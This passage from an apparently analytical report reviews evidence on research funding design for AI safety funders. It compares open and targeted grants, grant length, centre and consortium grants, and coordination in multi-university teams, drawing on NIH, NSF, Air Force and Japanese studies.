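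Open awards were worth about $50,000 over three months, while specified awards were worth about $150,000 over nine months. More money therefore can't explain the open awards' advantage, though it might explain HHMI's. However, the main sample covers only six open competitions, compared with 328 specified ones, and open applicants had much better odds of winning. Howell and colleagues found that the number of applicants or winners in a competition made no difference to the results.

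"Opening up Military Innovation" suggests that the Air Force's open awards work because firms bring in technology that the military didn't know existed, and can then show investors that a very large customer is interested. Anduril, a defence technology company, got its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. Few AI safety funders can offer grantees later contracts on that scale, so open awards probably won't have as large an effect in AI safety.

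### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets aside money for calls on subjects it chooses, much like the requests for proposals that AI safety funders use. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money such a call must offer to draw scientists away from their usual work.

He measured the distance between a call and a scientist's past publications with an algorithm that compares the topics in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. He then modelled the decision to apply as a trade-off between the expected funding, which depends on the size of the call and the number of competitors, and the difficulty of entering, which rises with distance from the scientist's earlier work. Leaving out competition would bias the results, because a generous call on a popular subject also attracts more rivals.

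Myers found that getting a scientist to shift research topic by one standard deviation of similarity takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an earlier draft, which put the increase at an extra $1 million a year. Together, the two figures imply a starting point of roughly $330,000 a year.

One standard deviation is a modest change. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a monkey study of a vaccine against SIV, a relative of HIV. The fourfold increase is what it takes to get the scientist to choose the SIV study over the dengue trial. Topic strongly affects whether scientists apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020)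 reports that being in the top 1% of similarity to a call has about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, whose work more than makes up for the expense. In the 2018 draft, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal, so this conclusion seems less settled than the switching cost.

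NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, so the topics weren't chosen at random. Scientists may avoid these areas for reasons other than distance, such as a belief that the problems are intractable, and that would make switching look more expensive than it is. Pressure from Congress could have the opposite effect, since lobbying tends to favour diseases where scientists already see opportunities.

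The fourfold figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI safety. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, so a biomedical researcher who changes fields has more to replace than a researcher who works mainly with software. But both have years of specialised knowledge that would lose value in a new field.

### Grant length and gaps in funding

None of these studies isolates the effect of grant length. Myers and Tham (2023) did so in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* by asking a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how a hypothetical grant of randomly varied size and length would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they were tenured professors. Someone whose job depends on results in three years may gain little from a five-year grant. Longer and larger grants both made researchers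 less concerned with speed, which suggests that much of the pressure to work quickly in science comes from competition for funding.

People's statements about hypothetical grants are weak evidence of how much they would change their behaviour. But the result fits Manso's theory, and it suggests that a longer grant can remove only part of the threat of losing support. This matters for AI safety because a researcher at a small non-profit with one funder has no job security comparable to tenure.

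Interruptions in funding are a natural experiment on the same threat. The Good Science Project, which argues for reform of US science funding, describes a study of laboratories whose NIH money lapsed for at least 30 days. Before the lapse, their staffing and research output resembled those of continuously funded laboratories. In laboratories with only one NIH grant, staff earnings fell by 20% relative to those in uninterrupted laboratories. The interruption had no effect on employment in laboratories with several grants, presumably because they could move money between grants. Several grants with different end dates may therefore protect a team about as well as one long grant, but they require more applications. Researchers report spending up to 44% of their time on grant writing and reporting, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

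### Freedom, duration and specified topics

The Hughes and Air Force studies both support letting researchers choose their own approach, though their settings have almost nothing else in common. The Air Force result is compatible with Aghion and colleagues' model, even though the model favours direction when an idea is close to a finished product, as much SBIR work is. The model assumes that the firm in charge knows which approach is practical. The Air Force often didn't know what technology was available, so its detailed specifications are closer to the earlier example of a manager who has picked the wrong components.

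An earlier study by Howell found strong benefits from SBIR awards at the US Department of Energy, whose topics typically cover a whole area, such as geothermal energy. Howell and colleagues suggest that this breadth is one reason for the difference in results, along with the department's larger share of new firms. This suggests that an alignment funder can specify the problem it wants solved, such as AI agents that hide their mistakes, but should be slow to specify the product, such as a particular detector. Myers's results suggest that even a broad call will mostly attract people who already work on related problems. If the problem is really neglected, it may be cheaper to recruit researchers at the start of their careers, before they have specialized.

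The evidence on duration is weaker. HHMI's longer appointments also came with more money, better feedback and a gentler first review, and nobody has separated the effects. The Air Force's open awards did better than specified awards that lasted three times as long, so freedom can help without a long grant, at least when firms are adapting technology they already have. For work that starts from scratch, HHMI's investigators took four or five years to outperform the comparison group, which is probably a better guide to how long grants should last.

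None of these studies measured integration. Azoulay and colleagues counted each scientist's papers, Howell and colleagues followed individual firms, and Myers studied individual applicants. Howell and colleagues also cite researchers who hold that open calls suit modular work, where one part can be swapped without redesigning the rest. The military has been moving towards modular equipment, so the Air Force may have tested open calls where integration matters least.

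Targeted calls are more relevant to integration. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said one reason to use them is that they can create "specific, integrated programs" that might not emerge from unsolicited grants. Myers measured who applied to such calls and how productive the grants were, but not whether the funded projects fitted together.

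## Centre grants compared with individual grants

Funders that want researchers to combine their work often pay for a centre, which costs much more than an individual grant. One of the more careful comparisons of the two comes from US research on tobacco use.

### The tobacco centres

The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, launched the Transdisciplinary Tobacco Use Research Centers in 1999, at a time when tobacco researchers were increasingly keeping to their own disciplines and breakthroughs seemed to be getting rarer. Each centre had to run at least three main projects, each about as large as a standard NIH individual grant. It also had to train researchers, fund small pilot studies, provide shared services such as statistical support, and collaborate with the other centres. The program aimed for integrated teams, and "transdisciplinary" meant that researchers should develop a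 common framework that went beyond their separate fields.

In *Assessing the Value of Team Science* (2012), Hall, Stokols and colleagues studied the six centres funded throughout 1999 to 2009. The centres had 39 main projects, 33 lasting five years and six lasting ten. For comparison, the researchers searched NIH records for individual grants in the same field, and tobacco scientists checked that the grants matched the centre projects in timing, length, scope and topic. One comparison group had 21 grants that ran for ten years, as the centres did, and the other had 39 grants that matched the centre projects in length and dates.

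| | Six centres (39 projects) | 21 ten-year grants | 39 matched grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers in year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Total papers after 10 years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Average authors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Average journal impact factor | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Projects with no papers | 1 | 0 | 10 |

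The six centres published only eight papers in total in their first two years. In the third year, they published more than either comparison group. By the fifth year, they had published 161 papers in total, compared with 128 from the ten-year grants. After ten years, they had published 61% more than the ten-year grants and more than twice as many as the matched grants.

Hall and colleagues suggest that the centres needed time to set up shared services and agree on goals, methods and vocabulary. Research from the program's first three years recorded conflicts, unproductive meetings, staff turnover and heavy demands on people's time. They also suggest that the centres were slower because they had more junior investigators, but this explanation is weak. About 26% of the centres' project leaders were assistant professors, compared with 14–15% in the other groups, but the centres also had the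 largest share of full professors, and the differences in rank weren't statistically significant.

A team can do some of this preparation before its grant begins. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* describes medical research teams whose publication rates rose almost as soon as they formed. The teams had to write joint proposals to compete for internal funding, so they had probably settled many of their working arrangements before the money arrived. This preparation also took time, but it happened before the measurement began.

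### Where the extra papers came from

The ten-year totals make the centres look more productive than their projects were, because they include papers from shared services, pilot studies and collaborations between centres. The individual grants had no equivalent activities. The centres' main projects alone produced about as many papers per project per year as the ten-year grants. The 39 projects ran for a total of 225 project-years and, at 1.66 papers per project-year, produced roughly 370 papers. The other 200 or so, about a third of the total, came from the additional activities.

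Hall and colleagues give no spending figures, but each main project was supposed to have a budget similar to an individual grant's, so those activities were an extra expense. Counting all their papers, the centres published about 2.6 per project-year, compared with 1.7 for the ten-year grants. If the shared services, pilot studies and training added 50% to the cost of each project, the centres would have published about as many papers per dollar as the ten-year grants. The extra cost would have to exceed 130% before the centres published fewer papers per dollar than the matched grants.

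The ten-year grants are probably the fairer comparison for the totals. Reviewers tend to renew grants that have already produced papers, so a group of ten-year grants contains few failures. Hall and colleagues filtered the centres in a similar way, by leaving out two that hadn't kept their funding for ten years. Most of the matched grants lasted only five years.

However, the result for the ten-year grants depends largely on one investigator, whose two grants produced 8.8 and 6.3 papers a year. Without those two grants, the group's average falls from 1.70 to 1.09, well below the centre projects' 1.66. A study of 21 grants can't show whether this investigator was a fluke or whether individual grants regularly support people this productive.

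The clearer difference is that the centres' projects were more consistent. About a quarter of the matched grants produced no papers at all, compared with one centre project in 39. Some of those grants may have led to papers that the databases missed because the papers didn't cite the grant number. Hall and colleagues point out that centre researchers had to present their progress twice a year and undergo site visits and a mid-term review. If this oversight explains the difference, a funder could add it to individual grants at much lower cost than building a centre. But the oversight might also discourage exploration, which brings more early failures in Manso's model.

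The study provides little evidence of whether anyone used the results. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent papers, so it describes the journal rather than any particular paper. Tobacco researchers on both kinds of grant also published in much the same journals, which left little room for a difference in impact factor.

### Measuring integration

The centres' papers had more authors, but author counts are poor evidence of integration. *Mapping the Impact of Transdisciplinary Research* (Stipelman, Hall and colleagues, 2014) placed the two sets of tobacco papers on a map of scientific fields, and the centres' papers spread more widely. This is some evidence that the centres reached beyond the usual disciplines, but the map can't distinguish a centre that combines genetics and psychology from one that publishes separate papers on each.

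Questionnaires can measure integration more directly. In *Measuring Collaboration and Transdisciplinary Integration in Team Science*, Mâsse, Moser and colleagues (2008) surveyed 216 researchers and staff at the tobacco centres about how they collaborated and how far they combined ideas from different fields. They tested the questionnaire's scales with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers to questions meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. The answers broadly fitted the expected pattern.

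A funder could use a scale like this to see in the second year, long before publications would show it, that a centre's groups are becoming less integrated. But the scale records members' opinions of their own collaboration, and people whose grant requires integration have a reason to report high integration. The survey also covered only people in the centres, so it can't show whether they were more integrated than researchers on individual grants.

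Few alternative measures are better. *Measuring quality and outcomes of research collaborations* found 89 measures of what collaborations produce, many of them simple counts. Only 16 came with a statistic on reliability (whether the measure gives consistent results) and 15 with one on validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). A more convincing test would have outside experts read a centre's main outputs and judge which ones could have come from separate projects.

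### Output per dollar

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), another part of the NIH, did adjust for spending when it examined its program project grants. These resemble centre grants because each pays for several linked projects and one or more shared services. NIGMS required the projects to offer "a distinct advantage over pursuing the individual projects separately".

NIGMS's *P01 Outcomes Analysis* (2016) compared program project grants with standard grants led by one investigator and with grants led jointly by two or more. The jointly led grants produced the most papers per million dollars, and 37% of their papers were among the most cited tenth for their field and year. Program projects, at 28%, did no better than single-investigator grants, at 29%. On a second citation measure, designed to allow comparisons across fields, none of the three did significantly better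 than the others.

Selection may explain some of the shared grants' success, since investigators chose their own partners and presumably had a reason to work together. Even so, the result suggests that a funder can get much of the benefit of collaboration by funding two or three laboratories together, without paying for a centre. In 2017 NIGMS replaced program projects with a new type of grant, which its *Team Science* says is for highly integrated teams with a common scientific goal.

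Comparisons of output per dollar also tend to favour small grants for a reason unrelated to collaboration. Berg (2010), in *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants*, found that papers per investigator levelled off as the investigator's total funding rose. Three-quarters of the project leaders in the tobacco centres already led at least one other grant. Giving more money to investigators who already have grants may produce fewer papers per dollar, whether it comes through a centre or an individual grant.

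The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* examined both research by NIH scientists in the agency's own laboratories and research the NIH funds elsewhere, mostly at universities. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, but the in-house research had more influence on clinical work. A funder that cares about practical use might therefore prefer the arrangement that produces fewer papers per dollar.

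The NSF's Engineering Research Centers, which bring university researchers together with companies, raise the same problem. Feller, Ailes and Roessner (2002), in *Impacts of Research Universities on Technological Innovation in Industry*, surveyed participating firms and found that they joined mainly for access to early-stage knowledge and less for specific products and processes. Counting licences or products would miss most of what those firms wanted.

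Joining a centre may also change how a scientist works. In *Influencing Scientists' Collaboration and Productivity Patterns through New Institutions*, Ponomariov and Boardman (2010) tracked the publications of scientists at a large centre spanning several universities. Affiliation was associated with more papers overall and more collaboration across disciplines, universities and sectors. But scientists may join a centre when they were about to collaborate more anyway.

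### Why the glue grants ended

In 1999 NIGMS began a program to fund integration separately from research. Its Large-Scale Collaborative Project Awards, known as glue grants, went to groups of scientists who already had their own funding. A group could receive up to $5 million a year for five years, renewable once. The money could pay for shared facilities, data and technology, but not for new research projects by individual members. NIGMS funded five such consortia, each working on a broad biological problem such as how cells move or how the body responds to serious injury.

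For *Process Evaluation of the Large-Scale Collaborative Project Awards (Glue Grants)*, Zuckerman and Srivastava (2010) interviewed the consortia's leaders and NIGMS staff, and concluded that the program's goals were unclear. In the first call for proposals, NIGMS promised both to solve major problems and to advance "integrative biomedical science", but did not explain what would count as success at either. Some grantees heard inconsistent views from NIGMS about whether to focus on their biological problem or on building resources for other scientists.

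The design also had a weakness that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The members' own grants still paid for most of their research and rewarded them for their own results. Zuckerman and Srivastava wrote that helping independently funded researchers collaborate doesn't guarantee that their goals will match a larger plan. In the Consortium for Functional Glycomics, which studied sugars attached to proteins and cells, some members became reluctant to share data that the consortium had promised to publish. The consortium asked for permission to decide which data to release, and NIGMS refused.

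The money paid for shared facilities and staff, but for little active management. NIGMS staff sat on each steering committee and gave advice, but left the direction of the research to the grantees. Reviewers also struggled to decide on renewals because nobody knew how much progress to expect from a project of that size. A consortium typically applied for renewal in its fourth year, and those that had started slowly had little to show by then.

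The main danger of integrated research is that one problem can disrupt all the work, as happened to the Alliance for Cellular Signaling. The consortium had planned its work around two types of normal cell, but the technique it needed for switching off genes did not work well in either. In 2003 it moved to another type, which many researchers considered less relevant to biology. The problem contributed heavily to NIGMS's decision to wind down its funding after five years. Separate projects on different cells would have spread that risk.

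The consortia also produced results that an individual grant would have struggled to produce. LIPID MAPS, which studied fats and related molecules, got researchers in several countries to agree on a new naming system in under a year, and the field adopted it as standard. Nobody had addressed the problem on a large scale since 1976. The injury consortium developed standards of care for trauma patients, which also came into wide use. These useful results count as integrated because one laboratory can't create a consensus.

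The main assessment of the glue grant program's results came after NIGMS had stopped inviting applications. *Assessing the Outcomes of NIGMS Glue Grants* (Preusch, 2010) dates that announcement to September 2009, more than a year before NIGMS asked scientists for their views on the outcomes. NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, May 19-20, 2011* (2011) reports that the program had spent $368 million over 11 years. An outside panel then found that every consortium had met some of its goals and some had a substantial impact, but that the program as a whole hadn't achieved enough to justify its scale and cost. NIGMS reported that the panel recommended ending the program in its existing form. The panel also thought that individual grants alone couldn't support projects of this kind, and recommended that NIGMS keep funding collaborative research in other ways.

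Budget pressure later led NIGMS to close another large program, the Protein Structure Initiative, which had received about $70 million a year since 2000. In its first phase, it paid nine consortia to determine protein structures in large numbers. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* (2013) quotes two crystallographers with opposing views of the program. Steven Almo, who led one of the consortia, said that it had sped up the development of robotic methods that benefited the whole field. Gregory Petsko said that many of its structures had turned out to be irrelevant to biology, and that a few hundred individual investigators would probably have chosen better proteins. Both could be right, since a large program can develop useful tools and still choose poorly what to study with them.

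### Large teams and new directions

Petsko's complaint resembles a broader argument that large teams develop existing ideas, while small teams are more likely to start new ones. The best-known evidence for this is *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

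Their measure depends on what later authors cite. If a paper opens a new direction, later papers should cite it without citing the older work it was based on. If it develops an existing idea, they should cite both. The disruption score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. For example, if seven later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both and ten cite only the older work, the score is (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that the paper completely replaced its references in later work, and a score of −1 means that everyone who cited it also cited them.

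Wu and colleagues found that scores fell as teams grew. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this decline, and most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. This makes it harder to argue that large teams just attract more cautious scientists. But people may join large teams when they want to do work that needs many people, such as testing or extending a known idea.

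The NIH has cited research on team size to support a proposed limit on the number of grants per scientist. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* accepts that small teams are more disruptive on average but argues that science also needs large ones. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, but few patients would have benefited without the years of work by Howard Florey and others to test it and learn how to manufacture it.

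The finding is only indirect evidence against centres because it concerns the number of authors on a paper, and the tobacco centres' papers averaged six authors, compared with four or five for individual grants. A centre can also let two people pursue an odd idea while its other staff maintain a shared dataset. The risk is that the centre's leaders put everyone on the shared plan because they promised it to the funder.

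### Who pays for the overhead

The tobacco centres' budgets paid both for research and for connecting it. The glue grants paid mainly for connecting research that other grants funded. This made NIGMS's money go further but gave it less influence over what members did. Centres that span several universities also have to pay to coordinate over a distance.

Centre grants can also create staffing and career problems. Three of the glue consortia struggled to recruit managers and specialists to run their shared facilities. The jobs were less secure than university posts and paid less than industry, and the ten-year limit on funding probably made them less attractive. Good Science Project describes a study in which people who finished their PhDs when teams in their field were larger had worse career prospects. Universities still mainly reward lead authors, so a junior scientist who spends two years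 making other people's data compatible may have little to show for it when applying for jobs.

The case for a centre is therefore strongest when a funder needs something that many researchers will share, such as a dataset, a standard or a set of tools, and can pay the people who maintain it salaries comparable to those of permanent posts. But the tobacco centres took about three years to reach a normal rate of publication and up to five to make up for the slow start. That is a long time in AI safety, where the systems under study can change within months. If two or three groups can solve the problem, a shared grant looks cheaper.

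## Surveys and interviews with collaborative projects

The evaluations of the tobacco centres and the glue grants judged whole programs, so they are less useful for explaining why one team combines its work while another, on similar terms, doesn't. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who study how organisations work, surveyed the leaders of NSF-funded projects to find out why.

### More universities, fewer results

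Their first study, from 2005, covered 62 collaborations that one NSF program supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose lead investigators came from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as projects with few disciplines. Projects with investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. The evolution research centre NESCent reproduces the study's summary in its reading list, *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*.

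The finding about disciplines is the weaker of the two. With 62 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss a real correlation of that size about half the time. Also, people who apply to a program for collaborative research may be unusually good at working with other disciplines.

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) then studied 491 projects. In both studies, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Collaboration On The Web* (2009), investigators filled in questionnaires about who took part, how they coordinated and how successful the project was. The larger study measured outcomes more broadly than a count of papers would, including new knowledge, new tools and the training of students.

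Of the coordination activities, dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge between investigators stood out as predictors of good outcomes. In the earlier example of a monitor for AI coding agents, dividing responsibility would mean agreeing who labels the test cases, and transferring knowledge would mean the engineers teaching the testers what their software can record. But the more universities a project had, the fewer coordination activities it reported, even though it presumably needed more coordination.

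Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis to test whether this shortfall accounted for the worse outcomes. The method splits the link between universities and outcomes into a part that runs through coordination and a part that doesn't:

c = c′ + ab

Here c is the total change in outcomes for each extra university, a is the change in coordination for each extra university, and b is the change in outcomes for each extra unit of coordination among projects with the same number of universities. The part of c that coordination doesn't account for is c′. Suppose each extra university is associated with 0.5 fewer coordination activities, and each activity with 0.4 more good outcomes. The change through coordination is then −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. If the total change is −0.22, coordination accounts for nearly all of it.

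In the real data, too little coordination explained the negative relationship. If this explanation is right, a funder can support projects that span several universities as long as it makes sure they coordinate as much as a project at a single university would. Meetings alone probably won't achieve this. In the 2005 study, bringing distant researchers together in person only slightly reduced the disadvantage of having several universities.

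### Why another university costs more than another discipline

A biologist and a statistician at the same university may have trouble understanding each other, but they can meet the same afternoon, and they share a calendar, a legal office and a set of accounting rules. Investigators at two universities may share none of these, even if they trained in the same field.

In a later essay, Cummings and Kiesler describe a project that needed to move equipment between two of its member universities but couldn't because of accounting rules and legal barriers. Other collaborations have to work around different term dates, or around one university that checks intellectual property before releasing anything and another that doesn't. Slides by Cummings, published by the science-team research association INSciTS, add differences in how universities pay PhD students, approve research on human subjects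 and charge overheads. These are plausible causes, but the slides present them as work in progress, and nobody has shown how much each one matters.

The National Research Council describes a study of 120 complex software and hardware projects in which working across cities and working across time zones were both associated with delays. People waited longer for replies, had to ask for clarification more often and redid more work. In projects with one main site and a few distant members, those members tend to have less influence, while projects split between two sites of similar size have more conflict and less trust.

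The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), the successor to the National Research Council's 2015 report, describes a study of more than 48,000 IT professionals at an Indian company who could submit ideas for improvements. When they moved from the office to their homes during the pandemic, they submitted as many ideas as before, but the average quality fell. When they later divided their time between home and office, they submitted fewer ideas. The researchers suspect that staff had fewer chance conversations. IT staff aren't research scientists, though, and the pandemic changed much else in their lives.

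A common remedy is to divide the work so that people at the same site handle the parts that need the most discussion. This makes coordination easier, but it also tends to turn an integrated team into a coordinated one. If the monitor's engineers and interpretability researchers work in different cities and exchange only finished components, they again won't discover until month thirteen that the detector is too slow. A funder that wants integration should try to put the most interdependent people in one place, even if they come from different disciplines.

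Resolution's founders make a similar case for bringing alignment researchers into one organisation. The NSF surveys partly support this case, but AI safety non-profits have no term dates or tenure committees, so the barriers between them may be lower than between universities.

### Other explanations for the survey results

Harder problems may need more partners. Suppose that easy projects succeed 60% of the time and hard ones 30%, regardless of how many universities are involved. If one-fifth of single-university projects and three-fifths of multi-university projects are hard, their success rates will be 54% and 42%. An evaluator would see a 12-percentage-point gap even though adding universities did no harm.

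The mediation result counts somewhat against this explanation. Difficulty could explain why the larger collaborations achieved less, but it's a poor explanation for why they coordinated less, since a team with a hard problem has more reason to divide up tasks and share what it knows.

Self-reporting is a more serious problem because it affects both halves of the mediation analysis. An investigator who feels good about a project may remember more coordination and also rate the results more highly, which would make coordination look more useful than it was. Investigators may also know less about what happened at other universities, so projects with many sites could seem to have coordinated less and achieved less only because the respondent had seen less of the work.

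The surveys also cover only projects that won funding. If reviewers in a collaborative program gave extra credit for a long list of partners, some projects may have won funding with weaker ideas. Cummings and Kiesler note in their essay that funders increasingly require proposals from several investigators. Lead scientists then have to find partners willing to join, possibly at the expense of the partners' own research. A partner recruited to satisfy a funder is unlikely to contribute as much as one the project needed anyway.

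### How many teams integrate their work

Questionnaires can record how many meetings a team held, but they are worse at showing whether those meetings changed anyone's work. In *Research Team Integration*, Balakrishnan, Kiesler, Cummings and a colleague (2011) used interviews about 52 research projects to sort teams by how they worked. They classed 50% as co-acting, 15% as coordinated and 35% as integrated. The integrated teams worked together on a common problem from the start, while the others mostly worked on separate parts.

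With so few projects, the real share of integrated teams could easily be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, even if the sample was representative. The classification also depends on what researchers remembered and on how the interviewers interpreted it. Still, if the figures are roughly right, a funder that pays for collaborations and does not intervene further should expect about half of them to be co-acting.

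Academic incentives help explain why. Cummings and Kiesler point out that university departments control permanent posts, while interdisciplinary centres usually can't hire tenure-track staff and depend on insecure budgets. The National Academies also concluded that rules on promotion, authorship and cost-sharing seem to discourage people from joining science teams.

Competition can discourage collaborators from sharing data. According to the National Research Council, scientists in a US biodefence consortium initially withheld data from one another because they feared a colleague would publish first.

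Some fields have changed the incentives so that scientists have a personal reason to contribute to shared resources. GenBank, the NIH's genetic sequence database, gets its data because scientists have to deposit their sequences before they can publish. The Alliance for Cellular Signaling, one of the glue-grant consortia, worked with the journal *Nature* to review and publish "Molecule Pages", standardised entries on individual molecules. *Nature*'s editors would vouch for the review process when a contributor came up for tenure. By 2010, the project had published 606 pages and had 203 more in preparation, even though NIGMS had wound down the consortium's grant. Neither case had a comparison group.

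### Dispersed teams are slow to give up

The NSF surveys can't show how long projects took to fail, because research projects rarely have a recorded date of failure. Mors and Waguespack (2021), in *Fast Success and Slow Failure*, found such dates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft standard and revise it in response to comments. The community either publishes the draft or lets it expire after 180 days without a revision.

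The study covered 5,250 drafts that teams of two or more people submitted between 1995 and 2003. The table shows estimated results for "distant" teams, in which every pair of authors is more than 2,500 miles apart, and "nearby" teams, in which no pair is. The estimates are adjusted for team size, experience and other factors.

| | Same organisation | Different organisations | Nearby | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
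| Chance of publication | 15.3% | 20.9% | 18.2% | 22.1% |
| Days to publication | 671 | 561 | 616 | 564 |
| Days to abandonment | 390 | 423 | 404 | 429 |

Dispersed teams succeeded more often and faster, but took longer to abandon the drafts that failed. Mors and Waguespack think people accept the trouble of working with a distant partner only when they have a promising idea. After making that effort, they may be reluctant to give up on the draft, or may find it hard to agree from a distance to stop.

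Part of the delay may be sensible, since a team with a better idea has good reason to keep trying longer. Mors and Waguespack doubt that the quality of ideas explains the delay, because dispersed teams would need a mix of unusually good and unusually bad ideas to produce both fast successes and slow failures.

Slow failure delays the next project, which in this community reduces the benefits of working with distant partners but doesn't cancel them. Mors and Waguespack imagine two teams that each work on one project at a time for 10,000 days. Using the figures for distance, they estimate that the distant team would publish 4.8 standards and the nearby team 4.1. That is an advantage of about 17% for the distant team, down from 22% on a single project. The advantage would disappear if the distant team took 529 days to abandon a failure.

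These results seem to contradict Cummings and Kiesler, who found that projects with more universities did worse. The most likely reason is how the teams formed. Nobody paid the standards writers to find a partner in another organisation, so they did it only when it seemed worthwhile, whereas NSF applicants may have added universities to improve their chances of a grant. This would also fit the success of NIGMS's jointly led grants, whose investigators chose their own partners. Writing a standards document at a distance is also easier than running an experiment that way. Even among the standards writers, teams with more pairs who were both distant and in different organisations were less likely to publish, once Mors and Waguespack had controlled for distance and organisation separately.

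Funders risk having a dispersed project keep using money and people after its members have privately lost hope. A program manager can end such a project. A funder without a program manager could set a date by which the team must make a case for continuing, much as the 180-day rule forces authors to revise a draft or lose it.

### One large group or several small ones

A big project also has to decide whether everyone should work together or in subgroups. Misra, Rippy and Grant's *Analyzing knowledge integration in convergence research* examined this question in one NSF-funded project on rising salt levels in fresh water. The project centred on a Virginia reservoir that supplies up to a million people, and brought together engineers, ecologists, social scientists and 42 local experts from organisations such as water companies and road agencies.

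The project's three leaders rated 15 papers, talks and other products from its first two years. They recorded how many people and disciplines contributed to each, how closely those people worked together and how far the result combined their fields. A clustering algorithm then sorted the products into three groups. Larger and more varied teams tended to produce more interdisciplinary work than small subgroups, which more often stayed within a single discipline.

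The large teams integrated their work through a leader who talked to members one at a time and put together what they knew, so their example doesn't imply that a funder should put everyone in one large group. According to Misra and colleagues, most of the insights that connected different fields came from intense discussion in small groups or from one person thinking alone, and few came from discussions among the whole team.

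This is weak evidence, since it comes from 15 products of one project, and the people who credited skilled leaders with integration were the project's own leaders. They acknowledge that the local experts might have rated the work differently. But it suggests why more meetings of the whole team may not help much. Someone has to understand several parts of the project well enough to connect them, and an ordinary grant seldom pays for the time this takes. Cummings and Kiesler add that most scientists have no training in management and learn it by trial and error.

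### What a funder could require

In 2015, the National Research Council recommended that funders require a collaboration plan in every proposal for team research and give reviewers criteria for judging it. It also recommended that applicants for interdisciplinary grants explain how they would combine their disciplines throughout the project. The 2025 report recommends that funders let teams spend grant money on travel, meetings, training and the time of members who aren't scientists, and that they require each team to plan how it will evaluate its own work.

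According to the newer report, little evidence supports such advice. The National Academies found that much of the research concerns teams in general, and that few medium-sized or large studies look at science teams. Scientists are busy and often reluctant to take part, and funders seldom pay for this kind of research. Courses in teamwork range from an hour to a semester, and some have no evaluation.

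The table rates the main practices based on the evidence above. "Moderate" means a large study supports the practice but didn't test what happens when a funder requires it.

| Practice | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A written division of tasks, with a named person for each | Survey of 491 NSF projects | Moderate |
| Scheduled exchanges of knowledge between groups | The same survey | Moderate |
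| A reason for each additional institution | Both NSF surveys, though the internet standards teams did better across organisations | Moderate for partners added to win a grant; weak for partners the team would have chosen anyway |
| Money for meeting in person | A slight benefit in the survey of 62 projects; indirect evidence from an Indian IT company | Weak |
| A date by which the team must justify continuing | Slow failures among 5,250 internet standards teams | Weak, because nobody tested such a deadline |
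| A leader with paid time for connecting the parts | Self-ratings from one project on fresh water | Weak |
| Personal credit for shared data and tools | GenBank and the Molecule Pages | Weak, because neither had a comparison group |
| Training in teamwork | Courses with inconsistent or missing evaluations | Very weak |

A written plan is easy to require but easy to fake, because applicants can copy a standard paragraph about monthly calls. Reviewers could instead ask what each group will need from the others in the first six months and what it will do if that doesn't arrive, which a co-acting team would find hard to answer.

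A funder could also test the more expensive practices on its own grantees, for example by randomly choosing which multi-site projects get a paid coordinator. But if it had 60 such projects and gave coordinators to half of them, it would fail to detect an increase in the success rate from 50% to 70% nearly two times in three, so several funders would probably have to run the same trial and combine their results.

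## Evaluations of research consortia

Research consortia bring together whole organisations, many of them competitors outside the consortium, whereas the NSF projects brought together investigators who shared a grant. Economists have studied industrial consortia most closely, because companies leave records of their patents and research spending.

### Japan's government-sponsored consortia

Japan's government has organised research consortia among companies for decades, usually paying part of the cost. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) gathered data on nearly all the consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, and matched about 145 of them to company records. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes that covered each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured success by how many patents the members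 took out in those classes before, during and after the project, compared with similar companies that hadn't joined. To check quality, they also counted US patents, since Japanese companies tended to file in the US only for their more promising ideas.

Companies outside a consortium also patented more in its field after it started. The government may have chosen fields that were already growing, or members' knowledge may have spread to other companies. Members' patenting rose more, but in the strictest comparison, which controls for fixed differences between companies, their advantage was only about 5% in US patents.

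The members' lead also shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Many consortia had to own any patents that came directly from their research, so a company had a reason to hold back a discovery until the project was over. Companies may also have needed time to build the shared results into their own research. In either case, an evaluation that ended with the funding would have missed much of the benefit.

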